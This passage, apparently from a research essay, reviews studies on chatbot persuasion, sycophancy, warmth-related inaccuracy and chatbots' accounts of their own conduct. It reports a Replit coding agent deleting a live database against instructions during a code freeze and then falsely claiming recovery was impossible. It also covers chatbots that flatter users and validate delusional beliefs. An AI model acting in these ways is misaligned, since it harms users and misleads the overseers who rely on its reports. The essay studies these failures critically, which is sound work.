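The comparison may also have been biased in favour of the human label. The researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human, and these may have been the group's most sceptical members. They didn't remove comparable sceptics from the AI-label group. They also had the AI write in a human-like, less polite style, which may have put off people who knew it was an AI, although style made no difference in Boissin and colleagues' experiment.

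Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially about health. This may be true, but experts have also been more persuasive on other topics. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief discussed it with the same chatbot. Some thought it was ChatGPT, some an expert, and others a fellow survey participant who disagreed with them. Compared with people who thought they were talking to a participant, those who thought they were talking to an expert became significantly less certain of their belief, but those who thought they were talking to ChatGPT did not. People who thought AI was more objective or knowledgeable weren't more persuaded by it, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade people by seeming impartial.

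*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes a review by Huang and Wang, who combined the results of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 people. AI and human communicators influenced attitudes and behavior about equally, though AI had less effect on what people intended to do. The speaker could still matter in particular settings, because differences in opposite directions may cancel out in the average. AI could have an advantage when people hear from political opponents, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments, and a disadvantage when they hear about vaccines.

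*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports debates in which people guessed afterwards whether their opponent was a human or an AI. Those who guessed AI had moved further towards their opponent's position, but it is unclear which caused which. Believing that their opponent was an AI may have made them listen more openly, because they thought nobody was judging them. Or being persuaded may have led them to guess AI, because they found it easier to credit a machine with an argument they couldn't answer.

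### Warning people that the chatbot is biased

People who see an "AI" label can still imagine the AI as either neutral or slanted. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested the effect of perceived impartiality more directly by telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their own side. Each of the 2,144 US participants held one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried over three rounds to persuade them of the economists' view, under instructions to be persuasive but truthful.

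Before the conversation, the researchers assigned people to one of four groups:

1. The first group saw no warning.
2. The second read a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them.
3. The third read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the opposing party. Republicans read about progressive websites, for instance, and Democrats about conservative ones.
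4. The fourth read a similar warning, along with true facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They also saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

People rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4. Their agreement fell by 1.20 points without a warning, by 0.93 after the warning about training data, and by 0.86 after the strongest warning, which included Altman. The strongest warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). Of the people who had agreed strongly with the mistaken belief, 34% reversed their view completely without a warning, compared with 22% after the strongest one.

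Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general caution did. This may help explain why the disclaimer about sunscreen advice had so little effect. Readers warned only that a system can be biased don't know which way to correct for it, unlike readers told that it favors the other party.

Somewhat more than 28% of the persuasion could have depended on impartiality. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT about their belief, so we don't know how much their answers would have changed without it. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people based on an answer they had given, and people selected this way tend to give less extreme answers when asked again. If a fifth of the 1.20-point drop would have happened anyway, ChatGPT caused a drop of 0.96 points, and the strongest warning reduced that by 0.34 points, or 35%.

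People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, according to a model that compared transcripts of the conversations in pairs. They showed little sign of dismissing ChatGPT or giving up on the conversation. This is roughly what Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance would predict, since people examined a suspect speaker's arguments more critically. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead suggest that the warning roused people's party loyalty and they looked for reasons to resist.

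The experiment is better evidence than the label experiments that seeming impartial makes a speaker more persuasive, because the researchers directly changed how biased people thought the speaker was. But most of the persuasive effect remained even after a warning that named the other party and showed a photograph. Disclosing the bank's interest had even less effect in the fund experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg.

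Lowering trust in AI more generally doesn't seem to help much either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading AI-written article influenced their reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A warning designed to reduce trust in AI-generated information did so, but it didn't significantly reduce the article's influence.

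### Claims by the dozen

If the speaker explains only part of a chatbot's influence, the message has to explain much of the rest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes these messages persuasive. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models. In most conversations the model tried to persuade people of a particular position, and the researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of people who hadn't had such a conversation.

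Researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Some, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, came from research on how humans persuade each other. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to each user helped by at most 1 point.

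Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims and found that strategies with more claims persuaded more. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

The most persuasive conditions contained about 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. At 0.3 points each, the 16.5 extra claims would add about 5 points. They could therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the actual 6.5-point difference in persuasion, if the claims caused the change.

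When chatbots made more claims, they also made more false ones. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims they rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A user would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims in a conversation under those conditions, and about one in an average conversation.

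The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of producing so many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. Persuasion didn't rise with the number of inaccurate claims once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if falsehoods don't add to persuasion, users can still come away believing them.

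These results don't show whether the speaker matters, because the researchers didn't vary who people thought they were talking to. The 44% is a share of the differences between conditions, not of the whole effect. If every model gained 3 points from seeming impartial, those points would be part of the effect in every condition but would explain none of the differences.

Hearing many factual claims can also change how people see the speaker. Nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes, the average length of the conversations. Some people may weigh a few and take the rest as a sign that the chatbot knows its subject. That would fit Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who attribute more intelligence to ChatGPT follow its advice more often. It would still be a judgment about knowledge, which people readily attribute to chatbots, rather than about whether the chatbot believes its conclusion.

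### When the AI disagrees

University of Michigan researchers reported in September 2026 that people discount AI that disagrees with them. This seems to conflict with the evidence that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories and economic misconceptions, and with Lu and colleagues' finding that people are especially open to AI when it disagrees with them.

But Lu and colleagues compared people's responses to an AI and to a human when each disagreed with them. People could discount both and still be more receptive to the AI. For example, someone might give an argument half its usual weight when it comes from an AI that disagrees with her, and a quarter when it comes from an advocacy group that does.

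People who disagree with a speaker can also discount the argument heavily and still change their opinion a lot, because they have more room to move. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, compared with 9.4 among all participants. For example, if a chatbot argues for a rent cap, a user whose support rises from 20 to 35 out of 100 has covered 19% of the distance to full agreement, while a user who goes from 85 to 90 has covered 33%. The first user's opinion changed three times as much, even though she gave the argument less weight.

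A long argument also gives people reasons to consider, besides the fact that the AI disagrees with them. In *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots argued live with 1,035 people against their most polarized political views, and those views became significantly less polarized. People may reject a bare opinion they dislike fairly easily, but find it harder to ignore reasons they haven't heard before. So when people discount an AI that disagrees with them, they may mostly give less weight to its conclusion, while its arguments still have some effect.

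### How much is left for belief attribution?

The belief route has the least direct support. Ballot and colleagues asked people who knew they were talking to an AI how much agency it had, using statements such as "The AI intentionally completed its responses". Their answers barely correlated with how far they changed their minds (0.02). With 185 people, a correlation as high as about 0.16 would still fit the data, which is also weak. The statements measured perceived agency rather than belief, but someone who attributes real beliefs to a chatbot would probably also say that it can choose its words.

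Making a chatbot seem more human doesn't reliably increase its influence either. In trivia experiments described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend*, people who rated an AI agent as more human-like changed their answers to match its answers less often. Similarly, in the population quiz, people who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT switched to its answers slightly less often.

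The effect of the human labels gives a rough estimate of how much belief attribution could add to persuasion. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, when people thought their partner was human, the conversation reduced belief by almost 14 points relative to the control group. About 6 of those points depended on the human label, and perceived neutrality accounted for about 4 of the 6. That leaves about 2 points, or roughly 15% of the total, for all the other differences people see between humans and AIs, including that humans have beliefs. In the other label experiments, the human advantage was smaller or absent.

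This estimate assumes that people attribute fewer beliefs to an AI than to a human. People say they do, but the habits of conversation may lead them to treat both as having beliefs during a conversation. If so, changing the label wouldn't change belief attribution much, and comparing the labels would miss most of its effect on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Belief attribution might contribute to this difference, but a simpler explanation is that a conversation can answer a user's objections and fit in more facts.

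A better experiment would have a chatbot argue for a rent cap after telling half of the participants that a coin toss had decided which side it would take. Both groups would get the same arguments, but those told about the coin toss would have no good reason to take the conclusion as the chatbot's own view. If the chatbot persuaded both groups equally, attributing beliefs to it would not explain any of its persuasive effect. People who knew about the coin toss could also infer that the chatbot was leaving out the other side's case, so the researchers would need to tell everyone that it was presenting only one side.

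For now, belief attribution probably explains a small part of the persuasion in these experiments, and facts and arguments much more. But most of the experiments gave people plenty of reasons to consider, so they didn't have to rely much on the speaker's own opinion. Labels have clearer effects when there is less to assess. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people doubt such headlines even when they are true.

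Similarly, if a chatbot gives an opinion without reasons, such as "I'd vote against rent control", a user can judge it only by what she thinks of the speaker. When it lists six studies of rent control instead, she can think about the studies whether or not she believes there is anyone behind the words. None of the persuasion experiments tested opinions given without reasons, where attributing a sincere belief to the chatbot could make the most difference.

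## False statements and chatbots' accounts of themselves

A user who decides that a chatbot is sincere has ruled out a lie, but not an honest mistake. With a human speaker, ruling out lies also rules out most elaborate fabrications. If a friend describes a study of rent control in Munich, with its author, year and main result, she may have the year wrong, but she is very unlikely to have made up the whole study by accident, so anyone who thinks she is honest can reasonably assume that it exists.

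A chatbot can make up an entire study without intending to deceive anyone. A user who looks for signs of a lie will find none, and may stop checking even though the study doesn't exist. Levine's truth-default theory suggests that many users won't look for a lie at all. Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance gives more reason for hope, because on their account people also check for incompetence.

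An ideal test would change only how sincere a chatbot seems and count how many of its errors people catch. The closest experiments instead made chatbots more conversational, friendlier or more agreeable, all of which could make them seem better-intentioned.

### Ginger and chemotherapy

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one of several sample prompts, and the assistant answered with false information in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants then rated the assistant's credibility.

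People trusted the conversational version more, even when its claims were absurd. Liao and Sundar explain this by saying that the style weakened the negative machine heuristic, which they define as including the idea that machines can't detect emotions. This is slightly puzzling, because judging whether ginger cures cancer doesn't require emotions. One possible link is Sundar's suggestion in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. People may take this to mean that the assistant has understood them, and so trust its facts too.

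The effect on trust is more certain than this explanation. An earlier conference abstract for the same experiment attributed the effect to social presence, the feeling of being with someone. Neither explanation is based on asking people whether they thought the assistant believed what it told them.

The researchers also varied how easily people could check the answer. Some participants had no way to check it within the experiment, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Some of this last group had to click it before continuing, and the rest could choose whether to click.

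The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check, and they were also less likely to accept the false medical claims. According to McVerry, nearly half of participants checked when they had the option.

People who chose to click may have been more skeptical to begin with, so the required check is the fairer test. The assistant also gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them distrust every answer.

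Other evidence suggests that specific corrections work better than general warnings. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, debunking a misleading article clearly reduced its influence, but a warning about AI did not. Only the two together removed its influence completely.

### Who checks, and what it gains them

People outside an experiment can check a chatbot's answer by opening another tab, though they rarely have a button that shows them the evidence. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people visited while answering six hard multiple-choice questions. A chatbot displayed an answer to each question and was right about half of them. Some participants saw plain answers, while others saw the same content with emojis and emotional words, starting with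 "Amazing question!"

Most people either always checked or never did. 82 people visited a website that wasn't an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never visited one. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor whether its answer was right had a significant effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, although the researchers measured this trust after the task.

These results count against the idea that a friendly manner makes people stop checking. However, the odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose by nearly as much, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more inclined to agree in general, rather than worse at spotting errors. It had no significant effect on how many questions participants got right.

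Visiting more ordinary websites didn't make people significantly more accurate either, but consulting other AI tools did. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. They also took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results, so people who checked could easily find a page that repeated the mistake.

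### Friendlier models, more errors

Training a model to be friendly can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. They compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions.

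| Questions about | Average rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by 7.4 points on average overall, which is substantial given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any of these averages and presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

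The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." A warm model is therefore less likely to correct the users who most need it.

Retraining alone doesn't seem to explain the warm models' errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the original models on replies rewritten in a cold style, the models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest scored lower on general knowledge. They had probably kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. Agreeing with users can't be the whole explanation either, because the warm models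 also made more errors on trivia questions where the user had expressed no opinion.

Instructing a model to be warm instead of retraining it had smaller and less consistent effects. The models tested are now old, and companies may use training methods that protect accuracy better.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects of warmth could combine. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and a user accepts half of its wrong answers, so 10% of its answers mislead her. If warmth raises the error rate to 27% and doubles the odds that she accepts a wrong answer, she accepts two thirds of the wrong answers, and 18% of all answers mislead her. These assumptions draw on two experiments with different chatbots, and warmth may not have both effects in practice.

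### Being told you are right

When people ask for advice about a conflict, whether the chatbot agrees with them seems to matter more than its tone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' actions in 51% of cases on average.

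The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. People who received endorsements rated themselves as more "in the right" than those who received criticism, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or try to repair the relationship.

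These gaps don't measure the effect of agreement alone, because the other chatbot criticized the user, which may have lowered people's certainty as much as agreement raised it. The experiments had no neutral version for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on these judgments. Telling participants that a human had written the reply also had no significant effect, although they trusted the supposed human more. Participants rated the agreeable chatbot 6% to 9% higher on trust than the critical one and were more willing to use it again.

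However, Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the agreeable and critical chatbots as equally objective, and suggests that they couldn't tell when a chatbot was too agreeable. The chatbots' wording may have helped to hide the agreeableness. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

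But people can recognize sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time.

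People may have noticed the agreement and thought they deserved it, so equal ratings for objectivity don't show that they missed it. Someone who already believes she was right will see an adviser who agrees with her as accurate rather than flattering.

Perceived objectivity may also increase the harm. In the experiment that measured it, the adviser's agreement had a larger effect on people who rated the adviser as more objective. This is what we would expect if people are more easily persuaded by advisers who seem impartial. But people gave these ratings after reading the advice, so those who had become more certain that they were right may have rated the adviser as more objective for that reason.

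### Building a false belief together

In most of these experiments, the chatbot supplies a false claim and the user accepts or rejects it. In *Hallucinating with AI*, a 2025 preprint published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that users and chatbots can also develop false beliefs together. She does not measure how often this happens.

Osler draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can happen partly outside a person's head, such as in a diary someone relies on to remember things. If the diary is wrong, the person's memory will be wrong too. A chatbot can also play this role, but unlike a diary, it replies. University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* calls this the "dual function" of conversational AI, which is a tool for thinking and also seems to be a partner in conversation.

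Suppose a tenant suspects that her landlord is spying on her and asks a chatbot to help organize the evidence. It arranges her notes into a timeline, agrees that the pattern is worrying and suggests other incidents that might fit. The next day she reads the timeline as support for her suspicion. If she thinks the chatbot sincerely shares her view, she may also count its agreement as a second opinion, even though almost everything in the timeline came from her.

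Nautilus cites the case of a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth at Windsor Castle in 2021, encouraged by his companion on the chatbot app Replika. This case can't show whether he would have made the same plan without the chatbot.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that in such conversations, the chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. They often rephrased what the user had written, extended it and then told the user how important it was. They sometimes dismissed evidence that users brought up against the shared belief. These findings come from conversations that had already gone wrong, so they don't describe ordinary ones.

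If a delusion is partly in the conversation, as Osler's theory holds, it should weaken when the person loses access to the chatbot and its saved history, much as someone who loses a diary forgets appointments. This may distinguish the theory from a simpler explanation, that the chatbot agrees too readily and the user believes it. A skeptic could prefer that explanation because it needs no theory about where thinking takes place, and could say that Osler has only renamed sycophancy. If the chatbot has simply persuaded the user, though, the belief should last longer after access is lost.

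Either way, less sycophantic chatbots should help. In Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, Osler expects resistance to them. Some users complained when OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company promised to make it "warmer and friendlier".

### The apology that a user ordered

Chatbots also make false statements about their own conduct, and these are especially easy to take as sincere. People don't usually confess to things they haven't done, so a person's confession is strong evidence. Journalists have treated chatbots' confessions as strong evidence too.

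In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated and shared a sexualized image of two young girls. Grok's account on X later posted, "I deeply regret an incident on Dec 28, 2025". The post blamed a failure in safeguards and said xAI was reviewing the matter. The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* reported this as an apology. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects similar reports, including a Reuters headline that began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to" the images. CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem.

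A user had asked for the apology. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* (Orland, 2026) describes another post from the same account, which dismissed the controversy with "big deal" and told people who couldn't handle innovation to log off. Another user had requested that post as a "defiant non-apology". The two posts work like a small experiment, because the facts about the image were the same but opposite requests got opposite answers.

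Grok would probably have written an apology on request whether or not xAI was fixing anything, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the apology is almost no evidence of a fix. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticizes newsrooms for treating the apology as a corporate admission. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) explained that a user had requested the apology, but still began by saying that Grok had "admitted" generating the images.

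The company itself responded very differently. According to User Mag, xAI at first sent journalists only an automatic reply that read "Legacy media lies." Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's safety team then published a statement that did not apologize for Grok and blamed the users who had prompted it. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) People who read only the earlier headlines might have thought the company had accepted responsibility.

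### The agent that "panicked"

Grok's apology was a reply to a stranger's request on social media. A coding agent, a chatbot that can also run commands, may have a record of its own actions to use when explaining them. In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by Replit when it deleted his live database during a code freeze, despite his instruction not to change anything.

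Lemkin shared screenshots in which the agent called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment". SFist (2025) reported that the agent admitted it had "panicked". Tom's Hardware reported that the agent wrote this after Lemkin pressed it to explain what had happened, and that it gave itself 95 out of 100 when asked to score its own bad behavior.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact in the agent's confession, that it had deleted the data. But the agent's claim that Lemkin couldn't restore an earlier version of the database was false. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's later post reporting that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known what recovery options he had. If he had believed the claim, he could have lost his data just as easily whether it was a lie or a mistake.

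The claim about panic was harder to check. In people, panic involves a racing heart and a rush of fear, so in Shevlin's terms it's a deep state, like nausea. The word probably came from people's accounts of similar accidents in the training text.

### What would be better evidence

A person explaining an accident can draw on a memory of it, however imperfect, while a chatbot writes its explanation from the conversation so far, anything it can look up and what it learned in training. If those sources don't record the cause, the chatbot has to reconstruct it, and research on introspection gives little reason to expect that it can reliably find the cause by examining its own processing.

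A chatbot's account of itself can also come from the user's question. Someone who asks "Why did you panic?" implies that the chatbot panicked, and a sycophantic model is likely to agree. A user can test for this by accusing a chatbot of something it didn't do, such as deleting a file that is still there. If it apologizes anyway, its other apologies are weak evidence of what it did.

A confession usually contains several claims, and some are easier to check than others.

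| Claim | What the chatbot may be drawing on | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I deleted the database" | Commands recorded in the conversation | Server and database logs |
| "I panicked" | People's accounts of similar accidents | Repeated reruns of the task, changing one condition at a time |
| "The data can't be recovered" | A guess about how the product works | The product's documentation, or an attempted rollback on a copy |
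| "The company is fixing this" | The wording of the request | A company statement, then tests of the product |

Logs show what a system did and in what order, but not always why. To find out why, engineers can restore a copy of the system and run the task again. If the agent deletes the database in 8 out of 10 runs with a particular error message and in none of the runs without it, the message is probably part of the cause, whatever the agent writes about its state of mind. According to NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so the agent's own account evidently hadn't established that.

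A company's statement is better evidence than its chatbot's, because the company can investigate and others can hold it responsible for what it says. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI apologized. NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes the company's explanation that the cause was an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot", separate from the language model. Someone with access to the code's history could check this explanation.

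A company also has reasons to choose the explanation that suits it best, as X's safety team may have done when it blamed users. Its explanation is therefore more convincing if it lets outside investigators examine the logs.

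## What a chatbot's persona should say about its views

When a user asks a chatbot whether rent control works, the developer has already influenced how the chatbot will talk about itself. Post-training can make the persona say "I think", say that it has no opinions, or report only what economists have found. Each wording prevents some misunderstandings and encourages others.

### Five answers to one question

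Suppose the user asks, "Do you think rent control works?" The developer could choose between at least five policies:

1. Deny having views: "I'm an AI, so I don't have opinions about rent control, but I can explain the arguments for and against it."
2. Decline to share them: "I'd rather not take a side on rent control, because it's a contested political issue. I'm happy to go through the evidence with you."
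3. Report the range of expert opinion: "Most economists expect rent control to reduce the supply of rental housing, and most studies agree. It does hold down rents for existing tenants, and some housing analysts think it could work alongside tax reform."
4. State a view with reasons and confidence: "I think it mostly backfires, because it tends to reduce the number of homes for rent. I'm about 85% confident of that effect, but much less sure that it outweighs the benefit to existing tenants."
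5. Speak as a plainly marked fictional character: "Here's how Rosa, a landlady I've made up, might answer: 'Cap my rents and I'll sell the building.'"

When a chatbot denies having opinions, the denial stops the user from thinking that it has weighed the matter and reached a conviction, but also encourages her to think that what it says next will be unbiased. A chatbot can give slanted answers without having opinions, just as a bathroom scale can read two kilos too high.

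A chatbot that declines to answer makes no claim about its own mind and gives the user no verdict to rely on. But on Grice's account, listeners look for a reason when a speaker tells them less than they asked for. The user may decide that the chatbot has an unpopular opinion, that the company has forbidden it to speak, or that the evidence is evenly balanced. If the question was about rent control, the last guess would be wrong, because most studies find that it reduces housing supply.

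When a chatbot reports expert opinion, it attributes each claim to people whose work the user can check, so she is less likely to take the claim as the chatbot's own. But she may overlook how much judgment goes into a summary. Two accurate summaries can leave opposite impressions of rent control. One might report only that 72% of economists in the Clark Center's poll expected a rent cap to shrink the supply of apartments, and the other only Kholodilin's finding that controls slow the growth of controlled rents.

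If the chatbot states a view, the user can see which way it leans and discount its answer as she would a newspaper columnist's. She can also assess its reasons as well as the speaker. But this approach invites users to attribute beliefs to the chatbot more than the other approaches do. She may assume that the chatbot held the view before she asked and will still hold it tomorrow, which is often untrue when the view is about a contested policy. Its stated confidence of 85% may also mean little, since the confidence models express can be a poor guide to their accuracy.

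A fictional landlady like Rosa is hard to mistake for the model or the company as long as she is labelled as fictional. That label can get lost when someone copies her words into an email or when a conversation runs long. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models drifted significantly from an assigned persona within about eight turns, so by the tenth message a user may not know whether Rosa is still speaking.

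Ghosh and colleagues recommend showing several characters at once, arguing that users defer to a single polished answer because they have nothing to compare it with. If a landlady, a tenant and an economist gave different answers side by side, the user would have to weigh them herself. But someone has to choose the characters, and a panel of two landladies and one tenant would lean to one side even if all three were honest. Ghosh and colleagues base their proposal on a review of existing research and have not tested it there. They note that researchers mostly evaluate such systems with automated measures or expert ratings rather than by studying users.

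### No opinions, but a slant

"I don't have opinions" can mean that nothing in the system holds a view, or that the system's answers don't favor a side. The first could be true without the second, so a chatbot that truthfully denied having a mind could still give most of its users a one-sided account of rent control. In the study of nine models and 24 political issues, more than half of the stances stayed the same under every way of prompting, whether or not there was any belief behind them.

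A persona's claim to have no opinions may even make such an account more persuasive, because it makes the chatbot look impartial. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT favored the opposing party, it persuaded them up to 28% less, so some of its influence seems to depend on looking impartial.

Suppose a chatbot's summary suggests that a rent cap would cut the supply of homes by 10%, when a fair summary would have suggested 7%. A user who suspects a slant might lower the estimate to 8%. A user who has just heard that the chatbot has no opinions may see no reason to adjust it. The second user is more cautious about attributing beliefs to the chatbot but ends up with a less accurate estimate of the rent cap's effect.

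This is only a plausible guess about how people would react. The experiments on labels and disclaimers changed what people heard about the chatbot, not what the chatbot told them about its own opinions. A direct test would give everyone the same summary, add "I don't have opinions, but..." for half of them, and measure how much they attribute beliefs to the chatbot, how neutral they think it is, and how much their opinion of rent control changes. If the denial made people attribute fewer beliefs to the chatbot but also made them see it as more neutral and change their opinions more, developers would have to decide whether it is worse for people to mistakenly attribute beliefs to the chatbot or to overestimate its neutrality.

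A chatbot's persona might say, "I don't have political convictions as a person does, but my answers can still lean one way, depending on how the company trained me and how you ask." This is more accurate than simply denying that it has political convictions. But it may not help much, because in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment a general caution about bias reduced persuasion less than a warning that named the direction. A more useful notice would describe a specific slant, such as "In tests, my answers about rent control were more negative than the research supports." However, a company that had measured such a slant would probably prefer to fix it rather than disclose it.

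Another approach is to separate facts from values. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a critique of an earlier version of the company's guidance, suggests that a model should identify which of its claims are empirical and which are value judgments, and that presenting both sides isn't enough. For rent control, the chatbot could say that the effect on supply is fairly well established, but that whether to accept it for the sake of existing tenants depends on what the user cares about. This guards against false balance about supply, but it doesn't remove the model's judgment, since someone has to decide which claims count as established and which consequences to mention.

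### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's (2025) *Model Spec*, published that October, makes objectivity the default. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, models should generally give relevant context without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights are an exception, so a model should plainly state that slavery is wrong. OpenAI explains that the goal of an AI assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

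OpenAI approves two answers to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" One says "I don't have any opinions on that" and offers to present several perspectives. The other begins "Hmm, I believe that it's a complex topic" and then gives the arguments of proponents and critics. The answers are compatible, because a person can believe that a topic is complex without having an opinion on it, but to users the first sounds like a machine disclaiming any views and the second like someone who has stopped to think.

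In OpenAI's sample answer to a user who insists that the chatbot pick a side, the chatbot says it is flipping an imaginary coin and landing on "YES". The coin toss makes it clear that the answer is performative rather than a considered view.

Users may not be able to tell when a developer has chosen the side a chatbot takes. In another example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply to the same question begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. To a user who doesn't, the performative reply looks exactly like a sincere one. OpenAI limits developers' freedom to choose a side where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT, and its usage policies forbid some forms of deliberate deception.

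OpenAI has since reorganized the *Model Spec*. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version lets the model take a side when asked, but otherwise tells it to approach questions objectively and not to say what it thinks people want to hear. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it has guessed their preferences. Fu and colleagues found that models shifted their answers to suit the user's apparent political group, which this rule would prevent if models followed it.

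The rule is easy to apply to "Argue that rent control backfires" but harder to apply to "Do you think rent control works?", because the user is asking for a view without saying which one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

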